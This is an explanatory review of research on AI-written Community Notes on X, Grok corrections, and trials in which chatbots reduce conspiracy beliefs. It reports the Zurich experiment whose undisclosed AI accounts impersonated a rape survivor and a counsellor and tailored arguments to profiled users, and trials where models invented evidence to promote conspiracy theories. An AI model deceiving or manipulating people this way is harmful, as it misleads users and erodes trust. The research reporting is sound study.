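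Studies disagree on whether X displays AI-written Community Notes more often than human-written ones. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) found that X displayed 18.0 percent of AI notes between September 2025 and March 2026, more than double the rate for human notes. Li and Bakker found that X displayed 13.1 percent of their own AI writer's notes and 18.0 percent of human notes. AI writers can pick promising posts from a list that users have already flagged, which raises their overall display rate. When an AI and a person write notes on the same post, the person usually writes first and collects more ratings. When the notes were written within an hour of each other, X displayed AI and human notes at nearly equal rates.

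These raters are volunteers who signed up to judge corrections. A "helpful" rating means that the rater thinks the note is good, and most raters probably never believed the claim. The ratings are therefore useful evidence that AI can write corrections that people of different politics consider fair, but they don't show whether believers accept those corrections.

### Why notes may miss the most contested claims

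To apply its rule that raters who usually disagree must both find a note helpful, X fits a model in which the predicted rating that user u gives to note n is

r(u, n) = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n).

μ is the average level of all ratings, i(u) is how generous the rater is, and f(u) and f(n) are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The remaining term, i(n), is the note's helpfulness that viewpoint doesn't explain, and a note needs a high i(n) to be shown.

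Suppose 300 raters on one side give a note an average of 0.9 and 100 raters on the other side give it 0.1. Its average rating is 0.7, so it would easily win a majority vote. Suppose also that the two sides sit at +1 and −1, all raters are equally generous, and the baseline is 0.5. The model then fits the ratings with f(n) = 0.4 and i(n) = 0, so the note stays hidden, however accurate it is. A note that both sides rate at 0.75 does far better, with an i(n) of 0.25.

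When believers in a conspiracy theory rate notes that correct it, their ratings can affect whether those notes are displayed. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 437,396 notes from before AI writers joined Community Notes and found that only 10.0 percent were ever displayed. Of the displayed notes, 30.2 percent later disappeared, more often on posts about health or politics. After a note appeared, raters whose views differed from its author's increasingly voted it down.

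The scale of viewpoints may also be the wrong one for this purpose. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second dimension of disagreement, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Two conservatives, for example, can disagree about whether a public health agency is lying. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided raters politically, X displayed 71.5 percent of those that also caused little disagreement on the second dimension, and 11.7 percent of those that caused the most. Some of the notes that X did not display may have been worse. But one would expect people who believe in a cover-up to differ from others in how much they trust institutions.

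AI writers also have an incentive to avoid such claims. Their daily limit depends on how many of their notes are displayed, so a note that splits raters counts against them. The Community Writer predicts which posts are likely to earn a displayed note, skips most of the rest on the largest list, and deletes its own notes when early ratings are poor, sometimes after only three ratings. A note also needs about ten ratings to have a chance of being displayed. Posts that circulate inside a small conspiracy community may have few readers who would request a note, and fewer who would rate it.

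There is a good argument for keeping the rule. X originally used majority voting, which let an organised community vote away notes on its own posts. In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors before and after the change and found that both became less polarised. The displayed notes also seem reliable. Miller and colleagues cite work by Allen and others in which 97 percent of the notes examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. However, the rule also keeps many accurate notes on divisive claims from appearing.

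### Effects on sharing and on the people corrected

Displayed notes probably reduce sharing. Miller and colleagues cite Slaughter and others, who found that reposts fell 46 percent after a note appeared. They also cite earlier work by Chuai and others, who found that notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 62 percent on average and roughly doubled the odds that authors deleted them. But *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) also cites an analysis of the full system that found no significant fall in engagement, probably because notes came too late. One estimate in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) puts the average delay at about 24 hours, by which time most posts have already reached most of their readers.

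This evidence comes from notes in general, mostly human ones, and no study seems to have measured the effect of AI-written notes on sharing separately. AI notes could reduce sharing more by arriving sooner. On posts where both the Community Writer and someone else proposed a note, the Community Writer was first 60 percent of the time. In Li and Bakker's trial, however, the AI notes that were displayed took a median of 7.4 hours to appear, compared with 5.9 hours for human notes.

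Fewer reposts protect other users from a false claim, but the person who posted it may keep posting as before. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note, using data from October 2022 to June 2024. It compared changes in posting between users whose note X displayed and similar users whose note stayed hidden. After a first displayed note, the number of original posts changed by −0.1 percent, with an interval from −2.7 to +2.6 percent. It found no significant change in the number of misleading posts either.

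The result was less encouraging than the average for the quarter of accounts whose earlier posts a GPT model judged most misleading. After a note was displayed, they posted 10.2 percent more than comparable accounts did. Their misleading posts rose by an estimated 8.3 percent, but that increase was no longer significant after adjustment for the number of comparisons. These accounts are the closest in the data to committed members of a conspiracy community. The comparison wasn't randomized, so something else could explain the difference, such as a news event that both drew a note and gave the author more to post about. Still, this result and the Twitter experiment together suggest that publicly correcting people who often spread misinformation doesn't make them more careful.

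### Corrections made through Grok

An ordinary user can also correct someone by calling on Grok in the replies. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) examined 100 disputes in January 2026, 20 on each of five subjects: election denial, vaccines, climate change, immigration and crime, and claims that mass shootings were staged. Users invoked Grok in 50 of the disputes and corrected the post in their own words in the other 50. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 human corrections (72 percent) had drawn at least one personal attack, and none of the Grok corrections had.

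The sample is small, but chance can't explain a gap that wide. With no attacks in 50 cases, the true attack rate is unlikely to exceed about 7 percent. The larger problem is that people weren't randomly assigned to use Grok, and those who choose to use it may be politer or less invested in the argument. The Grok group also included people who only asked whether a claim was true, which is less provoking than contradicting it.

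Two of the study's definitions probably also widened the gap. Caramancion counted only corrections that had received a reply. Grok normally replies to posts that tag it, so some of the corrections that tagged Grok may have had no human response. An attack also had to target the person making the correction, so an insult aimed at Grok wouldn't count.

Even if invoking Grok reduces abuse, that doesn't show that believers accept the correction. They may have read Grok's answer and reconsidered, or they may have dismissed it and seen no point in insulting a machine. The practical benefit may be to the people making corrections, who might correct false claims more often if they expect less abuse.

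### The missing experiment, and why it is hard to run

No field experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used an AI to correct conspiracy posts and measured the effect on the people who wrote them. Li and Bakker came closest, since some of their AI notes addressed conspiracy claims, but they measured raters' opinions. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) messaged Reddit users from accounts that appeared to be human or automated, but the messages were awards for good comments rather than corrections.

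Part of the reason is that researchers have limited access to the platforms. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes how the large platforms restrict what outside researchers can change or observe, and notes that automated accounts on live platforms raise ethical and legal concerns.

Those concerns became widely known in April 2025, when moderators of the Reddit forum r/changemyview revealed that University of Zurich researchers had run undisclosed AI accounts there for months. The accounts had posted more than 1,700 comments. Some posed as people with relevant experiences, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The researchers had also used AI to guess users' age, sex and politics from their posting history and tailor arguments to them. The users had not consented, and the forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI. The researchers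 replied that a realistic test required people not to know. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers agreed not to publish.

Unlike people who post on r/changemyview, members of a conspiracy forum have not asked others to challenge their views, so the case for asking their consent is stronger. Deceiving them could also do particular damage. If they discovered that a university had secretly used AI to change their minds, they would have good evidence of a real plot and would find later corrections harder to believe. Oda and colleagues conclude that platforms should label automated accounts, as X does with AI notes when it shows them to raters.

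Asking for consent can skew a study's results, because people who agree to let an AI correct them may be the ones most open to correction. The 2017 bot experiment partly avoided this problem by asking participants to follow an account without telling them what it would post, so they could not refuse because of the content. Researchers could similarly ask members of conspiracy communities to accept replies from a labelled AI without telling them what the replies would say, though more than a third of the people offered money to follow the 2017 account declined.

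## Randomised trials in which believers talk with an AI

Paid online surveys avoid most of the problems that delay field experiments, because participants have agreed to take part in research. But they are less realistic, since being paid gives participants a reason to read a debunking post that a believer on Facebook could scroll past.

The best-known trial of this kind is Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, published in *Science* in September 2024. Many psychologists had explained conspiracy beliefs by the needs they satisfy, such as a need for certainty or control, and inferred that facts would do little to shift them. Costello and colleagues suspected that believers had never met good enough counterevidence. Committed believers often know their theory in detail, and two believers in the same theory may rely on quite different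 details. A standard leaflet will therefore miss most of what any one person finds convincing, while a large language model can answer whatever that person brings up.

### How the 2024 trial worked

The trial had two experiments on American adults. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found credible, then the evidence or events that had led them to believe it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarised each description in one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), with 50 meaning uncertain. The analysis excluded people who named no real conspiracy theory, those who rated theirs below 50 and those whose theory the AI had summarised wrongly.

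The survey software then assigned about 60 percent of participants to a debunking dialogue and the rest to a control conversation. In the debunking dialogue, GPT-4 Turbo received the person's theory, reasons and rating, and instructions to persuade them that the theory was unsupported. It answered their reasons and they replied, over three rounds that took an average of 8.4 minutes. Control participants had a similar conversation with the AI about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. All participants knew they were talking to an AI. Afterwards, they rated the same sentence again.

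In the first experiment, belief fell 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group (95 percent confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). In the second, the difference was 12.3 points (10.1 to 14.7). The AI had no access to the web, but a professional fact-checker who examined 128 of its claims rated 127 true and one misleading.

These figures are from 2024, and the researchers have since corrected the underlying data. The fall is still about 20 percent in their revised abstract.

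### Twenty percent and twenty points

The 20 percent drop is relative to people's initial belief, so someone who starts at 80 and drops 20 percent falls 16 points, to 64. The Decoder's *Tailored AI counter-evidence can reduce belief in conspiracy theories, study finds* instead gives the drop as about 20 percentage points, which is more than either experiment found compared with its controls.

The percentage also compares the debunking group with its own earlier ratings. Belief fell in that group by 21.4 percent in the first experiment and 19.4 percent in the second, but it also fell in the control group, by 1.0 and 2.9 percent. So in the second experiment the dialogue itself accounts for a fall of about 16 percent.

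Most participants became less confident in their theory but still believed it, so the figure does not mean that a fifth of them gave it up. In the first experiment, 27.4 percent of the debunking group ended below 50, compared with 2.4 percent of the controls. Nearly three-quarters of the debunking group therefore still thought their theory at least as likely to be true as false. The averages imply that the group's belief fell from around 82 to around 65, which is between "uncertain" and "probably true".

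That is still a big change by the standards of this research. Costello and colleagues compare their effects, 1.15 and 0.79 standard deviations, with an average of 0.16 from a meta-analysis of earlier interventions. The comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage, because their sample included only belief ratings from 50 to 100, and this narrow spread makes the standardised effects larger. Their figures imply a standard deviation of about 15 points. A later trial by some of the same researchers asked a general question about a cover-up, and the answers covered the whole scale, with a standard deviation of about 26. Dividing 16.8 points by 26 gives roughly 0.65. Many earlier studies also tested people who hadn't been chosen for their beliefs and so had less belief to lose. Even so, 0.65 is about four times the earlier average.

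### Persistence and other theories

Costello and colleagues contacted participants in the first experiment again after 10 days and two months, and found no significant change in belief since the end of the conversation. About 14 percent didn't complete the follow-up. When the researchers assumed that all of them had gone back to their original belief, the effect was still 12.7 points.

The dialogue also affected belief in theories that nobody had discussed. Participants in the first experiment rated 15 common conspiracy theories before and after. Average belief in them fell by 3.1 points in the debunking group and rose by 1.6 points among controls. Two months later, the debunking group was still 2.5 points below its starting level. Because each person had never believed many of the 15 theories, the researchers also looked only at the ones each participant had rated above 50. Belief in those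 fell by 9.4 points after a debunking dialogue and by 3.3 points among controls. The controls had heard nothing against these theories, but when ratings are selected for being high, some will be lower the second time by chance.

In the second experiment, people who had the debunking dialogue were more willing to unfollow or ignore accounts that promote their theory, and to ignore or argue with people who believe it. Their intention to join protests in support of the theory did not fall significantly, though few had wanted to protest before the dialogue. People stated these intentions minutes after the conversation, and nobody checked whether they unfollowed anyone.

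### The correction

In February 2026 the paper won the Newcomb Cleveland Prize, awarded by the publisher of *Science*. In May its authors told the journal they had found errors, and in June *Science* issued an expression of concern, which warns readers about a paper while the journal looks into it. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, writes that the screening criteria in the article didn't match those in the analysis code, and that a mistake in merging data had added rows to the public dataset that didn't belong there.

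Screening errors matter in this trial because screening decides who counts as a believer. If the code had wrongly dropped people who did not change their minds, for example, the effect would look too large. Costello said none of the findings would change, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

On 29 September 2026 the researchers released corrected data in a new version of *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). The corrected data cover 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second, a total of 2,094, compared with 2,190 in the original article. The main analyses use the 2,044 who rated their belief before and after the conversation.

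The 50 people without complete ratings can't have made much difference. Even if all of them were in the debunking group and none would have changed their mind, including them would reduce the average fall in belief by about 4 percent, or half a point in the second experiment.

The researchers made two smaller changes to the analysis. They now analyse protest intentions only in the later of the second experiment's two survey waves. They also use the standard errors from their original code, which rest on stronger assumptions than the robust ones the article described. The choice of standard errors affects the width of the confidence intervals but not the size of the estimated falls.

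*Science* does not appear to have published the correction itself by early December 2026. The revised abstract keeps the 20 percent figure and the claims about persistence, other theories and deeply entrenched believers. The correction removed few people, so there's no obvious reason to doubt the main result.

Brendan Nyhan, whose work on the backfire effect gave him reason to doubt quick fixes, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced Costello, Pennycook and Rand's results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. This evidence from another laboratory counts for a lot because Costello, Pennycook and Rand also co-wrote most of the later trials.

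### Antisemitic theories and election fraud

*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, January 2025) tested the method on beliefs tied to prejudice. The participants were 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one of six antisemitic theories, such as the claim that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, supported the study.

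Some participants had a debunking dialogue with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a control group talked with it about working from home. A third group only read a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, with no arguments. Belief fell by 13.1 points more after the debunking dialogue than after the control conversation, a fall of 16 percent, and by 9.3 points more than after the statement. These results are close to those from 2024, which used a different company's model.

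The dialogue did not make participants overall feel more favourable towards Jews. Among the 266 who had rated Jews unfavourably at the start, ratings rose by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with controls. A month later, the difference from controls was no longer significant.

Of the 1,224 participants, 896 returned for a follow-up about a month later. Average belief in the debunking group had fallen from 82.3 to 67.4 during the experiment and stood at 70.3 at the follow-up, so the group had kept 80 percent of its fall. But Rabb and colleagues estimate that only 49 percent of the effect remained, largely because belief among the controls had also drifted down over the month. If half of a 13-point effect remained, the controls must have fallen by 5 or 6 points without any debunking. The 49 percent figure is the fairer one because it measures what the dialogue added. By that measure,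 the effect faded faster than the one in 2024 seemed to.

Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, ran two experiments before the 2024 US election with 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 election. They tested two kinds of debunking dialogue, one tailored to the participant's information and the other to their values. Both lowered belief compared with a control conversation and with a simple statement that the claim was wrong, and their effects did not differ significantly.

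### Theories about events still in the news

A language model's training data will include rebuttals of old conspiracy theories, but few rebuttals exist for theories about an event from last week. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes two trials that tested whether an AI can debunk these newer theories. The first ran from 16 to 24 July 2024, just after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in Pennsylvania, and included 472 people with conspiratorial views of the attack. The second ran from 16 to 18 September 2025, about a week after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, and included 1,042.

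Participants had at least five rounds of conversation with a Google model, Gemini 1.5 Pro in the Trump trial and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the Kirk trial. Belief in the theory they had described fell by 7.0 points in the Trump trial and 7.5 in the Kirk trial, compared with people who debated cats versus dogs. The dialogue reduced belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more, respectively, than a list of 15 checked facts did. Republicans began with stronger conspiracy beliefs than Democrats, but the researchers found no reliable difference between the parties in how much the dialogue reduced belief.

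In 34 of the Kirk conversations, seven of them with people in the believer sample, the AI wrongly told participants that Kirk had not been murdered, presumably because its training data ended before he died. The researchers kept those conversations in their main analysis, and excluding them did not substantively change the immediate results.

Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, presented the research on 1 December 2026 as evidence that chatbots can counter theories before they become entrenched. The research supports this, but belief fell by only around half as much as in the trials with established theories. This may be partly because participants were less sure to begin with. Their initial belief averaged 65 and 63 across the trials' belief measures, and the samples included people whose answers were only possibly conspiratorial.

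The later effects are mixed. Both follow-ups covered only other events and theories, so they can't show whether belief in conspiracy theories about the Trump shooting or the Kirk killing stayed lower. Two months after the first trial, 270 of the original believers answered questions about a second attempt on Trump's life. Those who had taken part in the debunking dialogue had about half the odds of saying that only a powerful few would ever know the truth.

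The Kirk follow-up did not repeat that result. A month later, 872 people answered questions about an attack on a Mormon church in Michigan, and the debunking group was about as conspiratorial about it as the controls (a difference of 0.5 points, with an interval from −3.3 to 2.4). The debunking group scored 3.3 points lower on popular conspiracy theories in general, a barely significant difference. After the researchers adjusted for who had returned for the follow-up, the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer significant.

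A second pre-registered analysis looks more favourable. It tests whether people whose belief fell furthest during the first survey were also less conspiratorial a month later, and estimates that 12 percent of the change carried over to the church attack and 19 percent to other popular theories. However, it compares people by how they reacted, which was not randomised, so those whose belief fell most may have differed from the rest in other ways. The researchers call the evidence suggestive, and the simple comparison between the groups deserves more weight.

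### When the AI asks questions, or argues for the theory

A 2024 experiment in the United States used a chatbot as a "street epistemologist", which meant asking people reflective questions about how they know what they claim to know, rather than arguing with them. Believers who talked with it became less sure of their theory, though those inclined to conspiracy thinking changed less. Participants who reflected on their beliefs without a chatbot also became less sure, so it's hard to credit the AI with much of the change.

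Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. They told the AI to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. Arguing for the theory raised belief substantially, and arguing against it lowered belief substantially, with no consistent advantage for the truth. People who heard the case for the theory rated the AI as more informative than those who heard the case against it.

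If people also move towards a false theory when an AI argues for it, the fall in belief in the debunking trials may only mean that the AI was articulate and had a lot of material. It doesn't show that participants have become better at telling true from false.

Some other results from the four experiments are more reassuring. Debunking produced more large changes of mind than promotion did, and a later correction reversed the effect of promotion. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting theories, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. However, the participants began undecided, so the experiments don't show how much an AI could strengthen the belief of someone already convinced.

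### Whether committed believers move less

When the 2024 trial came out, Costello told Axios, "It's not a miracle cure" (*Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories*, 2024). The effect was smaller among people for whom the theory mattered most. But results differ across trials on whether commitment makes a belief harder to change, and much of the difference comes from how researchers measured commitment.

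| Trial | Measure of commitment | Effect among the more committed |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Initial rating of the theory | Varied, but not in one direction |
| | Importance of the theory to the person | Smaller |
| | Belief in 15 other theories | No significant difference |
| Rabb and colleagues | Belief in six antisemitic theories | Smaller in the top quarter |
| Hopkins and colleagues | Strength of election denial | Larger |
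| Trump shooting | Initial rating of the theory | No significant difference |
| Kirk killing | Initial rating of the theory | Larger |

People who merely gave their theory a high rating often lost at least as much belief as others. This is partly arithmetic, since if everyone lost a fifth of their belief, a person who started at 100 would lose 20 points and one who started at 60 would lose 12. A high rating is also easy to give, and someone may rate the moon-landing hoax at 95 without having thought about it for years.

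How important a theory is to someone's worldview is probably a better guide to how members of a conspiracy community would respond. Among participants in the 2024 trial who gave their theory the highest importance, the effect was 5.8 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 11.4, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly the overall average. Among the tenth of participants who believed the most conspiracy theories, belief fell by 9.1 points, with an interval from 2.7 to 15.4.

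The dialogue also worked better on people who trusted institutions and generative AI. Even participants with the least trust in AI lowered their belief, by a median estimate of 9.8 points. But members of a community that thinks governments and technology companies are hiding the truth presumably have little of either kind of trust, and none of these analyses shows what happens when someone has little trust, considers the belief important and has friends who all share it.

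### Dropout and the wish to please

Participants can also drop out during the conversation, perhaps because the AI is annoying them. In the 2024 trial as first reported, 1.8 percent dropped out of the first experiment, with no sign that the debunking dialogue increased dropout. In the Trump trial, 32 people, about 8 percent, dropped out of the debunking group, compared with three from the irrelevant conversation and none from the group that read the list of facts. In the Kirk trial, 28 people, about 3 percent, dropped out of the debunking group.

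The researchers kept participants who dropped out in the main analysis and assumed that their belief hadn't changed. They also calculated Lee bounds, a range of estimates that allows for uneven dropout between groups. Even the least favourable estimate showed a fall in participants' belief in their own theories, compared with both the irrelevant conversation and the list of facts. Dropout therefore can't explain the main result. In the Trump trial, however, the dialogue's advantage over the list is less certain, because the uncertainty range around the least favourable estimate included zero.

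The participants who quit are the closest match in these trials to believers who close the chat window in everyday use. Some may have had a bad connection or run out of time, but those problems would also affect chats about cats and dogs, which few people quit. Paid participants abandoned arguments at two or three times the usual rate, and unpaid believers would surely do so more often.

A harder problem is that participants may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. After an AI has spent eight minutes telling them the moon landings were real, they can guess the purpose of the survey fairly easily.

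Rabb and colleagues designed their bare statement partly to test whether participants report less belief out of a wish to please. Participants who read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory knew what answer would look good, yet their belief fell only about 4 points more than the controls'. Even if a wish to please caused that whole difference, about 9 points of the dialogue's effect would remain. The test is imperfect because people may find it more awkward to hold their ground after a long, courteous conversation than after reading a single sentence.

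Other results are better explained by persuasion than by politeness. In the Trump trial, the dialogue lowered belief in a plot but did not raise trust in the official explanation. Participants trying to please the AI would have reported both changes. In the 2024 trial, belief was still lower two months later, when participants had less reason to remember which view the AI had argued for. When Costello and colleagues restricted their theory-promoting AI to accurate information, it lost most of its persuasive effect, although it was still instructed to argue for the same side. Participants who only wanted to agree with it would have had less reason to care about the quality of its evidence. Some of the reported change may still be politeness, but most of it is unlikely to be.

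### Who took part

The 2024 trial recruited its participants through CloudResearch, which supplies paid survey-takers. The first sample matched the US census on age, gender, race and ethnicity. As first reported, 72 percent of the people who completed the opening questions in the first experiment qualified as conspiracy believers, as did 65 percent in the second. The participants were therefore roughly the majority of Americans who take paid surveys, people who can name a conspiracy theory they find convincing when asked, rather than a fringe group.

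Active members of conspiracy communities must have been rare among the participants. If they made up 2 percent of the corrected sample, there would be about 42 of them across both experiments, with perhaps 25 in the debunking group, far too few for a useful separate estimate. The researchers also screened out people who couldn't or wouldn't write coherent answers to open questions (70 of the 1,190 who began the first experiment). This was a sensible precaution against automated responses, but it favours people willing to explain themselves.

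Costello and colleagues repeated the trial with people from Lucid, a supplier whose participants mostly do commercial surveys and pay less attention, and belief still fell by 11.0 points. However, everyone in that sample had signed up to answer questions for a reward.

Participants in these trials also couldn't choose to avoid a correction. They were told that they would talk to an AI, which then disputed something they believed, so the results can't show how many believers would start such a conversation themselves.

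Costello and colleagues write that nobody yet knows whether the dialogues would work on people who take part in conspiracy groups or events, and they think it "quite unlikely" that many committed believers would choose to talk to a chatbot. To reach more people, they suggest AI-written answers to searches about conspiracy theories and AI accounts that reply to posts on social media. Field experiments with human-looking accounts give some reason for caution about using AI accounts this way.

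Rabb and colleagues likewise call engagement a central challenge. They have put a public version of the chatbot online and suggest advertising it or asking people whom believers trust to recommend it. They also warn that believers may think the chatbot is part of the conspiracy, and propose disclosing its aims and instructions. That might reassure someone who already doubts the conspiracy theory, but a person who thinks universities and AI companies are involved would still have to trust them to publish the real instructions.

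## Trials that change one part of the conversation

Several parts of a debunking dialogue might change someone's mind. The AI presents evidence, stays polite and seems to have no stake in the argument, and the conversation makes people think about their belief for several minutes. Trials that compare the whole dialogue with a chat about cats and dogs can't separate the effects of these parts. Separating them would also show how corrections could reach more people. If evidence works on its own, it could go into a search result or a reply to a post, whereas a long, friendly conversation can only help people willing to have one.

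To find out which parts of a dialogue reduce belief, researchers randomly assign participants to versions that each change one feature. If belief falls much less in one version, the changed feature probably contributed to the effect. If belief falls just as far, the feature wasn't necessary, though it might still help when something else is missing. For example, if politeness and evidence could each persuade people on their own, removing either one would make no difference, and researchers could wrongly conclude that neither matters.

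### Eight versions of one dialogue

The first study of *Just the Facts* compared a standard debunking dialogue with seven variants, using GPT-4 and 1,290 believers.

| What the researchers changed | People | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard dialogue) | 333 | 10.9 |
| Told the AI to inform rather than persuade | 127 | 11.6 |
| Told the AI to keep its replies short | 137 | 13.8 |
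| Told participants the AI would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 131 | 11.9 |
| Left participants' own evidence out of the statement they rated | 164 | 13.3 |
| Asked for the first rating before participants set out their evidence | 137 | 10.3 |
| Told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence or reasoning was clearly less effective than the standard dialogue. In that version, the AI still told participants that their theory was false, but belief fell by about 7 points less (interval 2.8 to 11.4). Of the participants who started above the midpoint of the scale, 5.7 percent ended below it, compared with 16.5 percent after the standard dialogue.

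The other six results rule out only large differences. Each comparison could reliably detect only a gap of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard effect, so the study could easily have missed a feature that contributes a quarter of that effect.

Warning people that the AI would try to change their minds seemed to reduce its effect by about 2 points, with an interval from a 6-point reduction to a 2-point increase. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a trial on 60 British policy issues, found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced persuasion. The two results are compatible, and they suggest that debunking chatbots might persuade less if they published their aims and instructions, as has been proposed to win believers' trust.

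Two of the versions checked whether the effect came from how the researchers measured belief. The statement participants rate often includes their own evidence. Someone rating "the moon landing was faked, as the waving flag shows" might lower their rating after learning that a rod held the flag out, while still thinking the landing was fake. But leaving the evidence out of the statement did not shrink the effect, so people seem to have doubted the theory itself.

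The researchers also had a language model rate the AI's opening messages for 16 persuasive strategies. The AI that was told to inform rather than persuade used nearly as much evidence but made much less effort to build rapport, and belief fell as far as before. The AI that was told to avoid evidence was as friendly as in the standard dialogue, but it made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. So the AI didn't need to be friendly to reduce belief, and friendliness without evidence wasn't enough.

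When told to avoid evidence, the AI used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling instead. In 91 percent of conversations, its opening message acknowledged the emotions behind the belief and asked the participant to think about people affected by the event, such as the victims of 9/11. A participant who wanted to discuss the temperature at which steel weakens may have found this evasive. One of the study's analyses found slightly smaller falls in belief where the AI relied more on such appeals. Some of the 7-point loss may therefore come from what the AI added, rather than from the missing evidence.

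The researchers asked participants whose belief had fallen what had persuaded them, and most mentioned facts and logic that addressed their own claims. Their answers fit the experimental result but add little evidence for it, because people generally like to think that facts persuade them.

### One message instead of a conversation

The second study tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, on 903 believers. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard dialogue, by 11.8 after a single message written for that participant, and by 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated topic. The single message had an estimated 79 percent of the dialogue's effect (interval 58 to 101 percent). Of those assigned to the single message, 0.8 percent dropped out, compared with 5.1 percent of those assigned to the dialogue.

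This is encouraging for replies on social media, where few people will argue with a chatbot for three rounds. Shorter replies did not weaken the effect in the first study either, but they still averaged nearly 200 words each, or 588 per conversation. An ordinary post on X allows 280 characters, which is about 50 words. Neither study tested a single short reply.

The AI also had more information than it would on social media, because participants had already given their reasons. If someone posts "they faked it" under a NASA photograph, an AI would have to guess their reasons or ask for them.

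A public reply also has an audience, while participants read their message alone. In the Twitter experiment, people shared slightly worse sources after a public correction, but the experiment can't show whether the audience or the generic wording caused this. Testing tailored replies to real posts would help separate the two explanations. If the lack of tailoring was the problem, short AI replies could do a lot of good.

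### Beliefs that serve a need

Conspiracy theories plausibly satisfy psychological needs. Someone who has lost a job or a relative may find a plot less frightening than random misfortune, because people can expose and stop plotters. Someone who feels overlooked may enjoy knowing what others don't. People can also show loyalty to a group by publicly accepting a claim that outsiders ridicule. *Just the Facts* cites Mercier and Williams for versions of this last idea, in which conspiracy beliefs are closer to social signals than to attempts to find the truth.

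Economic hardship is linked to belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories, which fits the view that people believe such theories because they need them to be true. That need also explains why a believer might treat every rebuttal as part of the plot, since it gives them a motive to look for flaws in the evidence against the theory. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning.

The strongest form of the view predicts that counterarguments will barely move believers and that attending to their feelings will work better. These trials make the first prediction hard to maintain. After the standard dialogue in the second study, 23 percent of those who started above the midpoint ended below it. The second prediction also failed, since the AI that acknowledged feelings and offered no evidence did worst. But that is a weak test, because a few sympathetic sentences from a program won't give anyone a group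 of friends or a sense of control over their life.

The dialogue also lowered belief in theories that mattered most to people's worldview or that people close to them shared, which one would expect to be the hardest to change if beliefs were mainly a matter of loyalty or identity. In the second study, it lowered belief by 9.8 points more than the irrelevant chat did among people who called their theory very important, and by 14.7 points more among the rest, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Among the quarter of participants who reported the most agreement with their theory from people close to them, the dialogue lowered belief by 7.3 points more than the irrelevant chat did.

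The researchers say this addresses the strongest version of the concern that social networks keep such beliefs in place, but their estimates are too imprecise to support that claim. They estimate that belief would fall about 6.5 points less in someone whose friends all agree than in someone whose friends don't, with an interval from 19 points less to 6 points more. That range includes both no difference and a difference larger than the average effect of the dialogue.

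Having friends who share a belief is also different from being under pressure to keep it. A woman whose whole family suspects a cover-up in the Kennedy assassination may lose nothing by changing her mind, while the organiser of a group devoted to the theory could lose friends, status and a pastime. None of these trials varied what participants stood to lose. Participants gave their answers on a slider that nobody they knew would see. Researchers could vary the pressure by telling some participants that fellow group members will read their answers, or by letting those members respond to the AI's arguments.

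The needs-based view may better explain whether people see corrections than whether they accept them. A person who values a belief for the comfort or company it brings has a reason to avoid evidence against it, even if that evidence would persuade them. Trials that give the evidence to everyone assigned to receive it can't detect this avoidance.

### An AI that argues for the theory

Evidence may be what persuades people, but it doesn't have to be true. Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with undecided Americans, meaning people who rated a conspiracy theory between 25 and 75. Each participant could exchange up to ten messages with an AI that argued for or against the theory. In the first, second and fourth experiments, they allowed the AI to invent evidence. The table gives the average change in belief, in points.

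| Model | Rise when the AI argued for the theory | Fall when the AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

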